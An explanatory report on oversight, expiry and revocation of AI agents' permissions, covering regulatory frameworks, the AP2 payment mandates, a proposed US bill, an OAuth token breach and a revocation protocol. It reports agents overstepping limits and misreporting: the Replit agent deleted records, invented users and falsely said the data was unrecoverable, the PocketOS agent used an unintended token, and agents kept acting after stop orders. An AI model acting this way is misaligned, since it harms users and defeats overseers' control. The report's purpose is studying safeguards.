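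The agencies want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when the agent needs a person's approval. They say a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as deleting critical records. Under this rule, somebody at Amazon would have had to consider whether Kiro should delete the environment. The agencies also want agents to stop in uncertain situations and pass the problem to a human reviewer. The PocketOS agent was in such a situation when its login details failed.

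The hinge payment would still have gone through, because a routine invoice looks neither uncertain nor high-impact.

#### Review after deployment

Several of the recommendations apply after the first approval. Organisations should keep a registry of their agents and periodically compare it with the agents actually running. They should audit changes to privileges, arrange regular outside reviews of systems with privileged access, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce an agent's access.

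An organisation that followed all of these practices would probably notice many outdated permissions, but the agencies don't ask a named person to decide periodically whether a particular grant should continue. Comparing the registry with the running agents would show that the furniture maker's agent was genuine. An audit of privilege changes would pick up the bank transfer tool that the IT department added in August. Neither check would lead anyone to ask whether the company still wanted to pay every supplier on the March list.

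### Huang's criticism of supervising single operations

Kida Chung-Ta Huang, a researcher at Harvard, thinks rules like these apply to the wrong thing. A user approves a task in ordinary language, such as building a database. The agent carries it out through many small operations, and the system's controls apply to those, but the harm appears in the outcome. Huang argues that no major governance framework connects these levels, so a record may show that a user approved 47 operations without showing what they would lead to.

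Huang begins with the investor Jason Lemkin, who spent days building software with an agent from Replit, a coding company. Lemkin wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. A Meta researcher named Yue was using another agent, OpenClaw, to sort her email. She had told it only to suggest deletions and to wait for her approval, but its memory system dropped the instruction. It began deleting messages and kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand.

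These examples support Huang less well than they seem to. Lemkin's agent deleted records and Yue's deleted emails, and a control that blocked unapproved deletions would have stopped both. In the Amazon outage, which Huang also cites, deleting the environment was a single operation and was enough to cause the damage. Supervision of single operations was missing or failed in all three cases, so they cannot show that working supervision would have been insufficient. The 4,000 invented users are a better example, because a system could plausibly allow an agent to add each one.

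The criticism also fits some of the frameworks better than others. Huang is right that Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify the level at which people must oversee a system, but this leaves room for either approach. The article refers to overriding a system's output, which suggests single results, and to monitoring its operation for anomalies, which could cover a long sequence. Huang's description fits the British regime even less, because a senior manager has to keep a whole area of business under control and cannot escape that duty by showing that each step was approved.

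The six agencies had described the problem a month before Huang's essay appeared. Their guidance warns that agents may combine tools or actions "in unanticipated sequences" and turn minor errors into major ones. They recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with the approved ones and flagging differences between its stated intentions and its actions. When something goes wrong, they want investigators to study the whole system, including the people in it, because faults often come from interactions between its parts. Booth and colleagues raise a related issue for NIST: an agent may have permission to read each of several files, but a user may have no right to the answer it produces by combining them.

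Even so, Huang has found a real weakness. The agencies give their most concrete advice on single requests and actions, but for sequences they mostly set a goal and leave organisations to work out how to reach it. Huang thinks Singapore's framework has the same problem, because it largely relies on people identifying the main risks and the points for intervention before any harm builds up.

Huang's preferred remedy comes from *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which proposes that organisations delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome. Huang argues that if nobody can specify the outcome formally, the user has issued a licence rather than defined a task. This is a useful warning about open-ended instructions such as "fix the staging environment". But the furniture maker did specify its outcome, which was to pay every invoice that matched an order and a delivery. The September payment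 met that specification, which was six months old, so a software check would have approved the payment even though it was a mistake.

### Whether broad duties already cover renewal

A regulator could reply that no new rule about renewal is needed because existing duties already cover it. The duty to keep a business under effective control requires a manager to reconsider old permissions when circumstances change, just as it requires them to replace a broken lock. Likewise, a deployer cannot properly monitor a hiring agent under Article 26 without ever checking whether the agent is still suitable.

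A British case shows that such duties can apply to an individual who made no decision to cause harm. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank adequately supervised the supplier responsible for the platform. If an executive ignored a payment agent for six months while its vendor replaced the model, and the bank then broke a regulatory requirement, the regulator could make a similar case against the executive.

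Broad duties can also require action sooner than fixed dates do. Under a rule requiring renewal every six months, the furniture maker would have reviewed its agent in September, perhaps a week after it paid for the hinges. A manager with a general duty to keep control should have acted in July, when the dispute began. Fixed dates can also lead people to sign off without a real review, as nine people at Knight Capital did.

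The reply convincingly answers a bank that wants to know whether it can blame its software, but it is weaker guidance for an agent's manager, who has to work out what "reasonable" means before anything has gone wrong. Regulators and courts usually decide that afterwards, partly by looking at what careful firms were doing at the time. If few firms renew their agents' permissions and the leading official guidance doesn't call for it, a manager who left a permission in place without renewing it can argue that this was normal practice.

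Under a general duty of oversight, an agent's permission continues if nobody does anything, and an investigator cannot tell whether the manager considered the agent and was satisfied or forgot that it existed. When a permission has an end date, somebody has to decide to extend it, and the record shows who extended it and when. A sensible rule could combine a general duty to react to changes with a fixed date on which the permission ends unless a named person renews it.

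The binding duties cover only some firms and systems. The British regime applies to financial firms, and the European duties will apply to high-risk systems from the end of 2027. A furniture maker or a small software company would have only the voluntary advice.

| Framework | Named owner | Limited scope | Expiry | Renewal | Record of the later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers regime (binding) | A senior manager for each area | No specific rule, but effective control | None | No date. Reasonable steps may require it | No specific rule |
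| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Competent people assigned to oversight | Use within the provider's instructions | None | None, but suspension if a risk appears | Logs for at least six months |
| Singapore framework (voluntary) | Humans "meaningfully accountable" | Bounded permissions | Not one of its four parts | Not one of its four parts | Continuous monitoring |
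| Booth and colleagues for NIST (draft, no duties) | Proposes linking agents to specific users | Asks how to set it | Asks about revoking keys | Asks about updating permissions when tools change | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners (advice) | Responsibility assigned, but to no particular role | The minimum for the task | Credentials that end with the job | Audits and registry checks, without a named person's decision | Comprehensive logs |

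## Payment mandates for purchases made when the user is absent

None of the binding frameworks sets an end date for an agent's permission. In online shopping, Google and others have started building end dates and spending limits into the permission itself, so people can let agents buy things for them later.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without such limits. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway under a standing permission the user approved weeks earlier.

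When the user disputes the charge, three companies produce accurate records. The agent provider's records show that the user said not to buy, the retailer's show that the order came through the user's account, and the payment service's show the charge. But the agent provider never passed on the user's instruction, so the retailer could check the order only against the older, broader permission. None of the records connects the charge to the task of finding a shirt.

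This agent disobeyed a clear instruction, unlike the furniture maker's agent. Luitel wants retailers to be able to catch such an error. The agent provider would turn the user's request into limits that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes" and "no purchase". The user would approve these limits and the provider would sign them. Every request the agent makes would then carry a reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the limits before accepting an order.

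### Checkout and payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since passed work on the core specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in online. AP2's first version focused on card payments made with the user present. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version, which also covers purchases that an agent makes after the user has left.

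AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. One such company is the credential provider, often a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase.

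Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions for a purchase that the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. If the user is present, no open mandate is necessary. The shop signs the basket's contents, and the user looks at the final basket and signs a closed mandate of each kind.

A user who plans to be absent signs two open mandates beforehand. These contain the agent's public key, which lets others verify the agent's signature. A thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the agent's private key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The shop and the payment companies then check whether the purchase meets the user's conditions.

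They must do this with ordinary code rather than a language model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text from a source such as a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker. The user must also approve the mandates on a screen that no language model controls.

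The agent provider sometimes supplies the "user's signature" on a mandate. The user may sign with a digital credential from an outside organisation. Alternatively, the agent provider displays the terms on its own screen, collects the user's consent and then signs the mandate with its own key. The sample mandates in the documentation use an agent provider's key. Signing with the provider's key is simpler, but it is weaker evidence if the user and the provider later disagree about whether the user consented.

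### One delayed purchase, field by field

The documentation's sample purchase is a pair of gold SuperShoe trainers in a women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. Suppose the user signs the open mandates at noon and goes into a meeting. At 12:40 the shop cuts the price to $199, and the agent buys the shoes.

| Field | What the user approved | Which mandate | Who checks it | A purchase that fails |
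|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of the gold shoes | Checkout | The shop | Two pairs, or another colour |
| Price limit | Up to $200 | Payment | The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | The same shoes at $205 |
| Merchant | Demo Merchant | Both | The shop and the credential provider | The same shoes from another shop |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | Both | Everyone who verifies the mandates | An order at 1:05 p.m. |

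The agent first sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider. If the price is $205, the provider must refuse to release the payment details and return a receipt with an error. The shop would not have caught this, because the price limit is not in the Checkout Mandate. Hiding the limit from the shop helps the user, since a shop that could see it might charge exactly $200.

If the price is acceptable, the credential provider issues a token for this purchase, and the agent sends it to the shop with the Checkout Mandates. The shop compares the basket with the list of acceptable items. If the agent has ordered the wrong colour, the shop must reject the order even though the payment check has succeeded.

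The credential provider has its own list of allowed payees and should reject a purchase from a merchant that isn't on it. If the agent gives the provider a false payee, the merchant making the sale should still find that it isn't named in the Checkout Mandate. A dishonest merchant could ignore this, but the payment processor must also check that the payment belongs to the particular basket being bought.

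The date can be wrong in two ways. At 1:05 p.m. the open mandates have expired and no longer authorise anything. A user can also require payment within a set period, such as April, in which case the credential provider would reject a payment dated 1 May. The sample sets no such period.

Under AP2, if the shop cannot tell whether an order meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket, but this depends on someone noticing a doubt. To prevent duplicate orders, the agent must not sign a second purchase under the same mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. This protection is weakened because AP2 permits payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but does not require them to.

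In the sample, the agent signs the Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates were created, then signs the Checkout Mandate six seconds later. A real delay could be far longer. In one of the documentation's examples, an agent waits for concert tickets to go on sale, which might take months. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that allows the agent to finish its task, but the expiry field is optional. An open mandate without one could work indefinitely, like the permission in the shirt example.

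AP2 would have stopped the shirt purchase if the retailer had required a mandate, because a user who wanted only a search would not have signed one. If the retailer also accepted ordinary account tokens, the agent could still have bought the shirt as before. It could also have used an old open mandate for shirts if the user had signed one and forgotten about it.

### Direct debit and later refunds

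A direct debit is an older kind of standing permission. A customer signs once, and an electricity company then collects money from the customer's bank account for years. The customer often sets no maximum amount, so the consent is less detailed than the consent for the shoes.

Customers accept this partly because they have strong rights later. Under Britain's Direct Debit Guarantee, they can cancel at any time by telling their bank, and the bank must refund a payment taken in error. The euro area's core direct debit scheme lets consumers reclaim a payment within eight weeks without giving a reason. A customer who has forgotten about a direct debit can therefore recover recent payments without proving what they intended when they signed.

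AP2's closest equivalent is a Payment Mandate that an agent can use repeatedly. The user can set how often it is used, from daily to yearly or on demand, as well as a maximum number of payments and a total budget. These limits are much tighter than those on a typical direct debit. But AP2 does not give the user a right to a refund, and it only recommends that the agent's software provide a way to manage active mandates. A shopper who pays by card presumably keeps the card's usual protection, although the issuer's rules may not cover a purchase that the shopper authorised in advance and then regretted.

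### What a mandate cannot settle

#### A badly translated instruction

The agent drafts the mandate, but AP2 does not specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. In the concert example, the user asks for two tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to record, but the seat location is harder because AP2 identifies goods by item number, and the tickets may not have numbers before they go on sale. The agent might end up with a mandate for any two tickets under $1,000, and the user, in a hurry, might approve it. If the agent then bought seats at the back, every later check would confirm that the purchase was authorised.

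Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, gives a similar example, in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. AP2 requires that the user be shown the translated instruction before signing, which helps. Luitel also proposes that the agent provider keep the original request so that investigators can compare it with the approved version. AP2 defines no mandate field for the user's own words. Privacy is a reason not to share them with the shop, but somebody should store them in case the translation is disputed.

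#### A purchase the user no longer wants

Suppose a friend gives the user the gold shoes at 12:20, while the agent is still waiting for a lower price. At 12:40 the agent buys a second pair. The item, price and merchant match the mandate, which has not expired, so the payment goes through, much as it did for the furniture maker's hinges.

A short expiry makes this less likely because there is less time for anything to change. It would not work for tickets that go on sale in three months, because the mandate has to last until then. The agent could ask again just before buying, but popular tickets might sell out before the user replies. In the sample purchase, the shop accepts returns for 30 days, which solves the problem of unwanted shoes better than anything in the mandate does, but many concert tickets can't be returned.

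#### Who bears the loss

One can argue that nothing is missing here either, because the user chose the limits, signed them and accepted the risk that the agent would spend the money. This is fairly persuasive for a pair of shoes, since the user knew they could lose at most $200. It is less persuasive if the agent drafted the limits badly, or if the agent provider signed on the user's behalf.

The AP2 documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer and others as parties who might be accountable for a wrong purchase. The mandates and receipts are meant to help payment networks decide among them, but the specification does not cover how to resolve disputes, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. If a shopper complains after a year, the shop might have deleted its copy.

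The evidence could also count against the user. According to the documentation, shops would use a signed Checkout Mandate in disputes, and a shop that can prove the user authorised these shoes has a good case for keeping the money.

The two sets of mandates support accountability better than the furniture maker's record does. The open mandates show which conditions the user approved and when, and the closed mandates show when the agent chose a purchase. An investigator can see how much time passed between the two and can ask the user about the open mandates, but only the agent signed the closed ones.

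### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill would require consumers' agents to follow some of these practices. It would give users of large online platforms a right to act through an agent of their choice, much like the delegation right that Zhang and Xu propose.

The bill calls such software a "custodial user agent". *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office published in June, defines this as a software agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Luitel and Davis Wright Tremaine describe the main provisions of the July bill in similar terms.

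The authority must therefore have limits, and the user must be able to withdraw it. The June draft directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to make rules that let users withdraw it easily and require prompt notice to the platform. The draft allows a platform to block an agent after the user withdraws consent but does not expressly require it to. It also sets no date by which the authority must end, so an agent the user has forgotten could keep its access for years.

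The bill would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and provide them on request, except any the user has told it to delete. These records would help the shirt buyer find out what the agent did. But the buyer also lacks evidence connecting the user's instruction with the retailer's and payment service's records, and Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require such evidence.

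The bill gives the technical work to NIST, whose concept paper on agent identity left consumer agents for later. Under the June draft, NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols or, if none existed, publish model standards. These would cover credentials with limited scope, ways to verify an agent's identity, immediate withdrawal of authority, and records that others can audit. AP2 might be a candidate for part of this, but it would need a better way to withdraw a mandate.

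Beyond record-keeping, the draft also sets standards of conduct that could matter for old permissions. It forbids an agent to act inconsistently with the "directions or reasonable expectations of the user" and requires it to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The shirt purchase would plainly break the first rule. The second pair of shoes might break it too if the agent had read the friend's message about the gift, because the user could reasonably expect it to stop. This duty is close to that of a human agent under section 3.09 of the Restatement, and no field in a mandate can express it.

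Breaking these rules would expose the agent's provider to FTC penalties or removal from the register of approved providers, but it would not determine who pays for the shirt. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, or specify when an agent can legally bind its user. The June draft would set up a working group on harm from agents' actions that result from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake", but the group's proposals would concern harm to businesses and the government, not to consumers.

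The U.S. Senate bill *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is not law. Its official record lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day he introduced it.

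## Withdrawing permission: the Context.ai tokens and long-running agents

Senator Warner's bill would let users easily withdraw an agent's authority. Many online services already allow this through the OAuth standard. But people can withdraw only the permissions they remember, and an agent may have started work that continues after they withdraw its permission.

### How OAuth gives and withdraws access

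Before OAuth, people who wanted an outside application to use their account usually gave it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks. The application had to store the password and had far more access than it needed, with no time limit. Users could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application too.

OAuth uses tokens instead. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts, without revealing her password to the printing service, and approves the printing service's request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, which the photo site accepts as proof that the service may fetch the photos.

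Access tokens often expire quickly, so the authorisation server can also issue a refresh token. The application stores this and exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires. The new token can cover the same access or less, and the user does not have to consent again. A permission can therefore last for years even if each access token expires after an hour.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an application can ask the authorisation server to cancel its tokens, for example when a user uninstalls the application. Servers that follow this standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, and it is recommended that they can also revoke access tokens. Some services check every access token with the authorisation server, so a revoked token fails the next time it is used. Others accept self-contained tokens, which include a signature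 and all the necessary details, without checking with the server. These tokens may keep working until they expire, even after the user has withdrawn permission. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that a revocation may reach some servers later than others.

Users can withdraw access in their account settings, and a company's administrators can do it for employees' accounts. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) explains that any attempt to use a revoked token produces an error. Google also ends some permissions automatically. Nylas' *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?* lists several triggers, including six months without use and, for refresh tokens that cover Gmail, a password change. A token that doesn't cover Gmail could survive both if somebody uses it regularly, and use by a thief presumably counts.

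### The "Allow All" consent at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In 2026 an intruder got into its systems using a token that gave the AI company Context.ai access to a Vercel employee's Google account.

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The product's agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in users' other applications. In its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), Context.ai writes that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer, but its Google settings appear to have let an employee grant this access on their own. Context.ai has an obvious interest in pointing to those settings. Vercel does not discuss the settings or the employee's consent in its bulletin.

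Arcade (2026), which sells a different way of connecting agents to accounts, explains why agent products ask for so much access. Developers often don't know which applications a user will want the agent to use, so they request access to many. The agent also works while the user is away, so the developer keeps refresh tokens on its own servers, where one break-in can open accounts at many organisations. Arcade is promoting its own product, but its explanation fits this case well.

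In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in the AWS environment that ran the office suite. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment, which ended the product. The intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens by then. Closing the environment would not have disabled the copies, because Google decides whether to accept a token for a Google account.

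It is unclear how the intruder got into Context.ai. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that the security company Hudson Rock traced a malware infection to a Context.ai employee in February. The employee had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) treats the infection as the confirmed start of the attack and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai does not mention malware in its statement. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the link between the infection and the attack unconfirmed.

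According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's account on Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations, and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. The intruder then reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a customer's software reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read it back, and Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had read any of those. Customers had to switch this protection on for each variable, according to Trend Micro, but Vercel has since made it the default.

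### When the tokens stopped working

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai releases the office suite. The Vercel employee signs up on an unpublished date |
| February 2026 | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer, according to Hudson Rock |
| March 2026 | Context.ai discovers the intruder, tells one customer and closes the product |
| 10 April 2026 | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key, according to that customer |
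| 19 April 2026 | Vercel and Context.ai publish their accounts. Context.ai says it is informing all affected customers |
| 22–23 April 2026 | Vercel reports that it has found more compromised accounts |
| 16 October 2026 | Vercel closes the incident |

Neither company has published the date the employee's token stopped working. Arcade reports that Context.ai's OAuth application was taken down after the incident, but gives no date. On 19 April Vercel urged administrators at other organisations to check immediately whether anyone there was using the application, which it thought might have hundreds of users. Wiz published instructions for finding and revoking tokens that were still active. Vercel and Wiz evidently thought some of the old consents might still work, weeks after Context.ai had discontinued the product they were for.

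Context.ai says it learned about the stolen tokens only on 19 April, partly from Vercel, which is why most affected users heard nothing in March. A company that closes a product no longer needs its users' tokens, so Context.ai could have revoked them all in March without knowing which ones the intruder had. It has not said whether it did.

Revoking the tokens then might still have been too late for Vercel. Trend Micro estimates that the intruder entered the employee's Google account in March and moved into Vercel's systems in March or April. These dates are also uncertain, because Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024 and later corrected it. The customer who received OpenAI's warning said the leaked key had existed only at Vercel. If that is right, the key had leaked from Vercel at least nine days before Vercel told its customers, although this does not show that Vercel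 knew about the leak.

### An intruder's decisions and an employee's old consent

An intruder, not an AI agent, decided to enter Vercel's systems and read its customers' secrets. Arcade points out that nobody tricked a language model or exploited a flaw in one. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspects that the attackers used AI to work faster, but he bases this mainly on their speed. Unlike the PocketOS deletion, then, this was a harmful act that a person chose, and the difficulty is identifying that person. A seller using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the data for $2 million, but a Google analyst quoted by The Hacker News thought the seller was probably an impostor.

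The employee had agreed to let an office tool act in a Google account. That permission could still be useful to a thief even if the employee had stopped using the tool or the tool no longer existed. Google could not tell from the token that somebody else was now using it. If Vercel's managers had asked who approved the intruder's access, they would have found an employee who had approved only the tool's access. The employee could have given that approval without anyone at Vercel considering whether the company should trust Context.ai.

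Even finding a record of the employee's consent could be difficult. According to Trend Micro, many Google Workspace subscriptions keep records of OAuth activity for six months by default. If the employee signed up in summer 2025, the record might have been deleted before April 2026, although an active permission would still appear in the administrator's settings.

Withdrawing the Google token could not undo the rest of the breach. Vercel warned customers that deleting their accounts would not be enough, because a copied database password would still open the database. Customers had to replace each exposed secret at the service that accepted it.

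### Why an agent's work can outlast its token

An agent's work can also continue after its permission is withdrawn even if no one has stolen a token. Suppose the furniture maker's payment agent instructs the bank on Thursday morning to pay an invoice on Friday. That evening, the purchasing manager decides to stop the agent and revokes its token, and the IT department shuts down the program. The bank still pays on Friday because it checked the token when it accepted the instruction and doesn't check again.

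*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes several measures that people might mistake for a complete stop.

| Measure | What it achieves | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a task | A service accepts the request and may try to stop | Work that the service has passed on or can no longer interrupt |
| Shutting down the agent's program | That program stops running | Queued jobs, scheduled tasks and work at other companies |
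| Revoking a token | Services that check the token refuse it | Operations they have already accepted, and other credentials that the agent obtained with the token |
| Confirming that one service has no work left | That service has finished | A message on its way from another service |

Cancellation is a request to stop a piece of work, while revocation removes the permission behind it. An agent can agree to cancel a task and still have a valid token, or lose its token while a job it started runs elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents pass tasks to each other, both treat cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the service tries to stop the work but does not promise that everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang think this is sensible, because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop.

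Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop controls in software for building agents. It found that some work continued after a cancellation or timeout, and some ran again.

### Retiring grant A and keeping grant B

In Zhu and Wang's main example, a worker, which is a program that carries out jobs for other programs, has permission under two separate grants, A and B. They don't say what the jobs are, so suppose the worker orders parts for the furniture maker. The factory manager made grant A, and the repair workshop manager made grant B.

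Under grant A, an agent has reserved 500 hinges at a supplier and queued a message for the worker to confirm the order. The factory manager then withdraws the grant. The agent acknowledges the cancellation, its token stops working and its program closes. But the message is still in the queue, so when the worker reads it, it confirms the order and the factory receives the hinges.

If the company keeps the worker and changes nothing else, the worker may go on using the factory's permission. Deleting the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop the workshop's orders. Zhu and Wang's protocol aims to end everything that depends on A without disturbing work that B permits.

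#### Retiring the grant

A central ledger first records that grant A has ended. From then on, no one can use A to issue new permissions or expand existing ones. The ledger also saves a list of every message sent under A that might still be in transit. The hinge order can still go through at this point, because the supplier's system may not have received notice that the grant has ended.

#### Blocking new effects at each service

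Every service where grant A could have an effect must then install what Zhu and Wang call a fence. Once the fence is in place, the service refuses any new action that relies on A, even if the agent started the work much earlier.

If the supplier accepts the hinge order in the short period between the ledger's entry and the fence, the order stands, but the supplier's system must later issue a receipt showing exactly what it accepted and that it did so before the fence. Each service works out the sequence from its own log, so the companies' clocks do not need to agree.

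#### Accounting for messages in transit

Suppose the factory's system reports that it has nothing left to send, and the supplier's system reports that it has received nothing. Both reports can be true while a message is travelling between them.

The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier. Every message must have one record of being sent and one final outcome: the receiving service accepted it, the fence refused it, or it expired. If T is the set of messages on the ledger's saved list, the check is:

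sent messages = T = messages with a final outcome

The identifiers have to match individually, because comparing totals could miss a lost message if another message appeared twice. Acceptance alone is also not enough, since the receiving service must still account for the job that the message started.

#### Keeping work that B permits

For each job, the system records which combinations of grants are sufficient and which one the job is using. If either manager may order screws, the sufficient combinations are {A} and {B}. If an expensive drill needs both managers' permission, the only sufficient combination is {A, B}.

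If the factory manager withdraws A while the worker is ordering screws under it, the order can continue under B, but the system must first check that B is still valid. It then switches the job to B in a single step, without changing the order, and records the switch. The drill order cannot continue under B alone. The hinge order also cannot continue if the factory alone had permission to buy hinges, unless the supplier accepted the order before the fence.

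The switch keeps legitimate work going, but because of a grant made months earlier, the workshop manager may now have to answer for screws that the factory wanted. The record would show when the order moved to grant B, but the protocol does not require a person to consider whether the workshop wants the screws. An organisation could add that step for larger purchases.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

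The services send signed reports to a program that combines them and gives one of three results.

*Stopped* (Zhu and Wang call this "quiescent") means that every service on the list has installed its fence, the messages match, and each job that used A has ended, moved to another valid grant or received the necessary receipt. *Not stopped* means that there is evidence that something is still active, such as the hinge message in the queue. *Cannot tell* means that evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because the supplier's system has not replied.

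If the hinge message is in the queue and the supplier has not replied, the result is *not stopped*, because the queued message is a known problem regardless of the missing reply. The program never changes either unfavourable result to *stopped* just because time has passed.

Even a result of *stopped* means only that grant A can cause nothing new at the listed services. The worker may still be working on the workshop's orders. Hinges from an order the supplier accepted before the fence will still arrive, and somebody would need separate permission to cancel the order or return them.

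Zhu and Wang prove that *cannot tell* is sometimes the best possible answer. Two suppliers might have systems that neither list pending work nor offer a fence. One has nothing left to do, while the other will place a delayed order tomorrow. They look the same from outside, so any method that certifies the first as stopped will also wrongly certify the second. A reliable expiry date could resolve the uncertainty, which is one reason to choose end dates carefully. Without one, the answer may always be *cannot tell*, and the factory manager will have to telephone the supplier or block the payment at the bank.

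The answer would probably have been the same for the Context.ai breach. A fence at Google could have stopped the employee's token from working there. But the intruder had also copied secrets that opened databases and other services belonging to Vercel's customers, and Context.ai could hardly have listed them all. Zhu and Wang exclude services missing from the list, and their method cannot erase information that someone has already read.

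### Seventeen test cases and 44 altered records

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker that had already scheduled an action acknowledged the order to stop and then attempted the action anyway.

With cancellation alone, the test service accepted the late action in both cases. It also accepted the action in the one case where the ledger had retired the grant but the service had no fence. With a fence, it refused the action both times. It also refused after a restart and when an older copy of the program tried to act on outdated information. The worker behaved the same way each time, so it is fairly clear that the fence made the difference.

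The other cases included moving a job from A to B, an unfinished job, a message in transit and a service that revealed nothing. All 17 gave the expected outcome, and a separately written checking program confirmed each one. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example so that a message was sent after the grant had ended. They recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes. The checker rejected all 44.

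Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected outcomes themselves, so these perfect scores show only that their program follows its own rules in those cases, not how often it would fail in others. The actions were harmless entries in a local file, with no live bank, supplier or cloud service involved. Zhu and Wang tested cancellation alone and a retired grant without a fence, but they assessed the weaknesses of token revocation and program shutdown by reasoning rather than experiment.

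They also prove mathematically that the protocol will not wrongly certify a grant as stopped. The proofs cover far more situations than the 17 cases, but they assume that the list of services is complete, that every relevant action passes through a fence and that the services report accurately. An organisation would have to show that these assumptions hold for its own systems. PocketOS could not have listed every service its agent might reach, because the agent found a token that nobody had meant to give it.

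Outside companies would also have to cooperate. The furniture maker can keep its own ledger of grants, but it cannot install a fence at its bank. Unless the bank lets customers block payments it has already accepted, the manager who revokes the agent's token on Thursday evening still has to call the bank before Friday.

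## Setting limits, expiry and renewal for an organisation's agents

The furniture maker could have set an end date and a spending cap on the agent's permission in March. A permission with an end date stops working even if everyone has forgotten it, whereas a manager has to remember the agent to call the bank on Thursday evening. A spending cap limits what the agent can pay before the permission ends.

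### A budget for the procurement agent

The figures in this example are imaginary. Suppose the agent may pay up to 40 invoices a day and up to $10,000 on each. The average invoice is $600, so on a full day it pays about $24,000, although its permission would let it pay $400,000. The most it can pay under one approval is:

invoices per day × limit per invoice × working days

| Approval | Most the agent could pay | Likely payments at $600 an invoice |
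|---|---|---|
| 250 working days, about a year | $100 million | $6 million |
| 21 working days, about a month | $8.4 million | $504,000 |
| 21 working days, with a cumulative cap of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A manager who approves the agent for a year is probably thinking of the $6 million, and may not notice that the permission covers almost 17 times as much. Approving the agent for a month at a time cuts the risk by more than 90% without blocking any ordinary invoices. The cap reduces the risk further, because the agent must stop once its payments total $500,000.

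At the usual rate, the cap lasts about 21 working days. If a fraudster got the agent to pay invoices of $10,000 each, the cap would run out after 50 of them, early on the second day. A cap that runs out early is therefore a useful warning. The company might want room for a busy month, though, and a $600,000 cap would last 25 days at the usual rate.

Twelve monthly approvals would still let the agent pay about $6 million over the year, but it could never pay more than $500,000 before a person reviewed it again. The payment service, rather than the agent, should keep the running total. If the company started a second copy of the agent and each copy kept its own total, together they could pay $1 million before the next review.

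### How many organisations set limits

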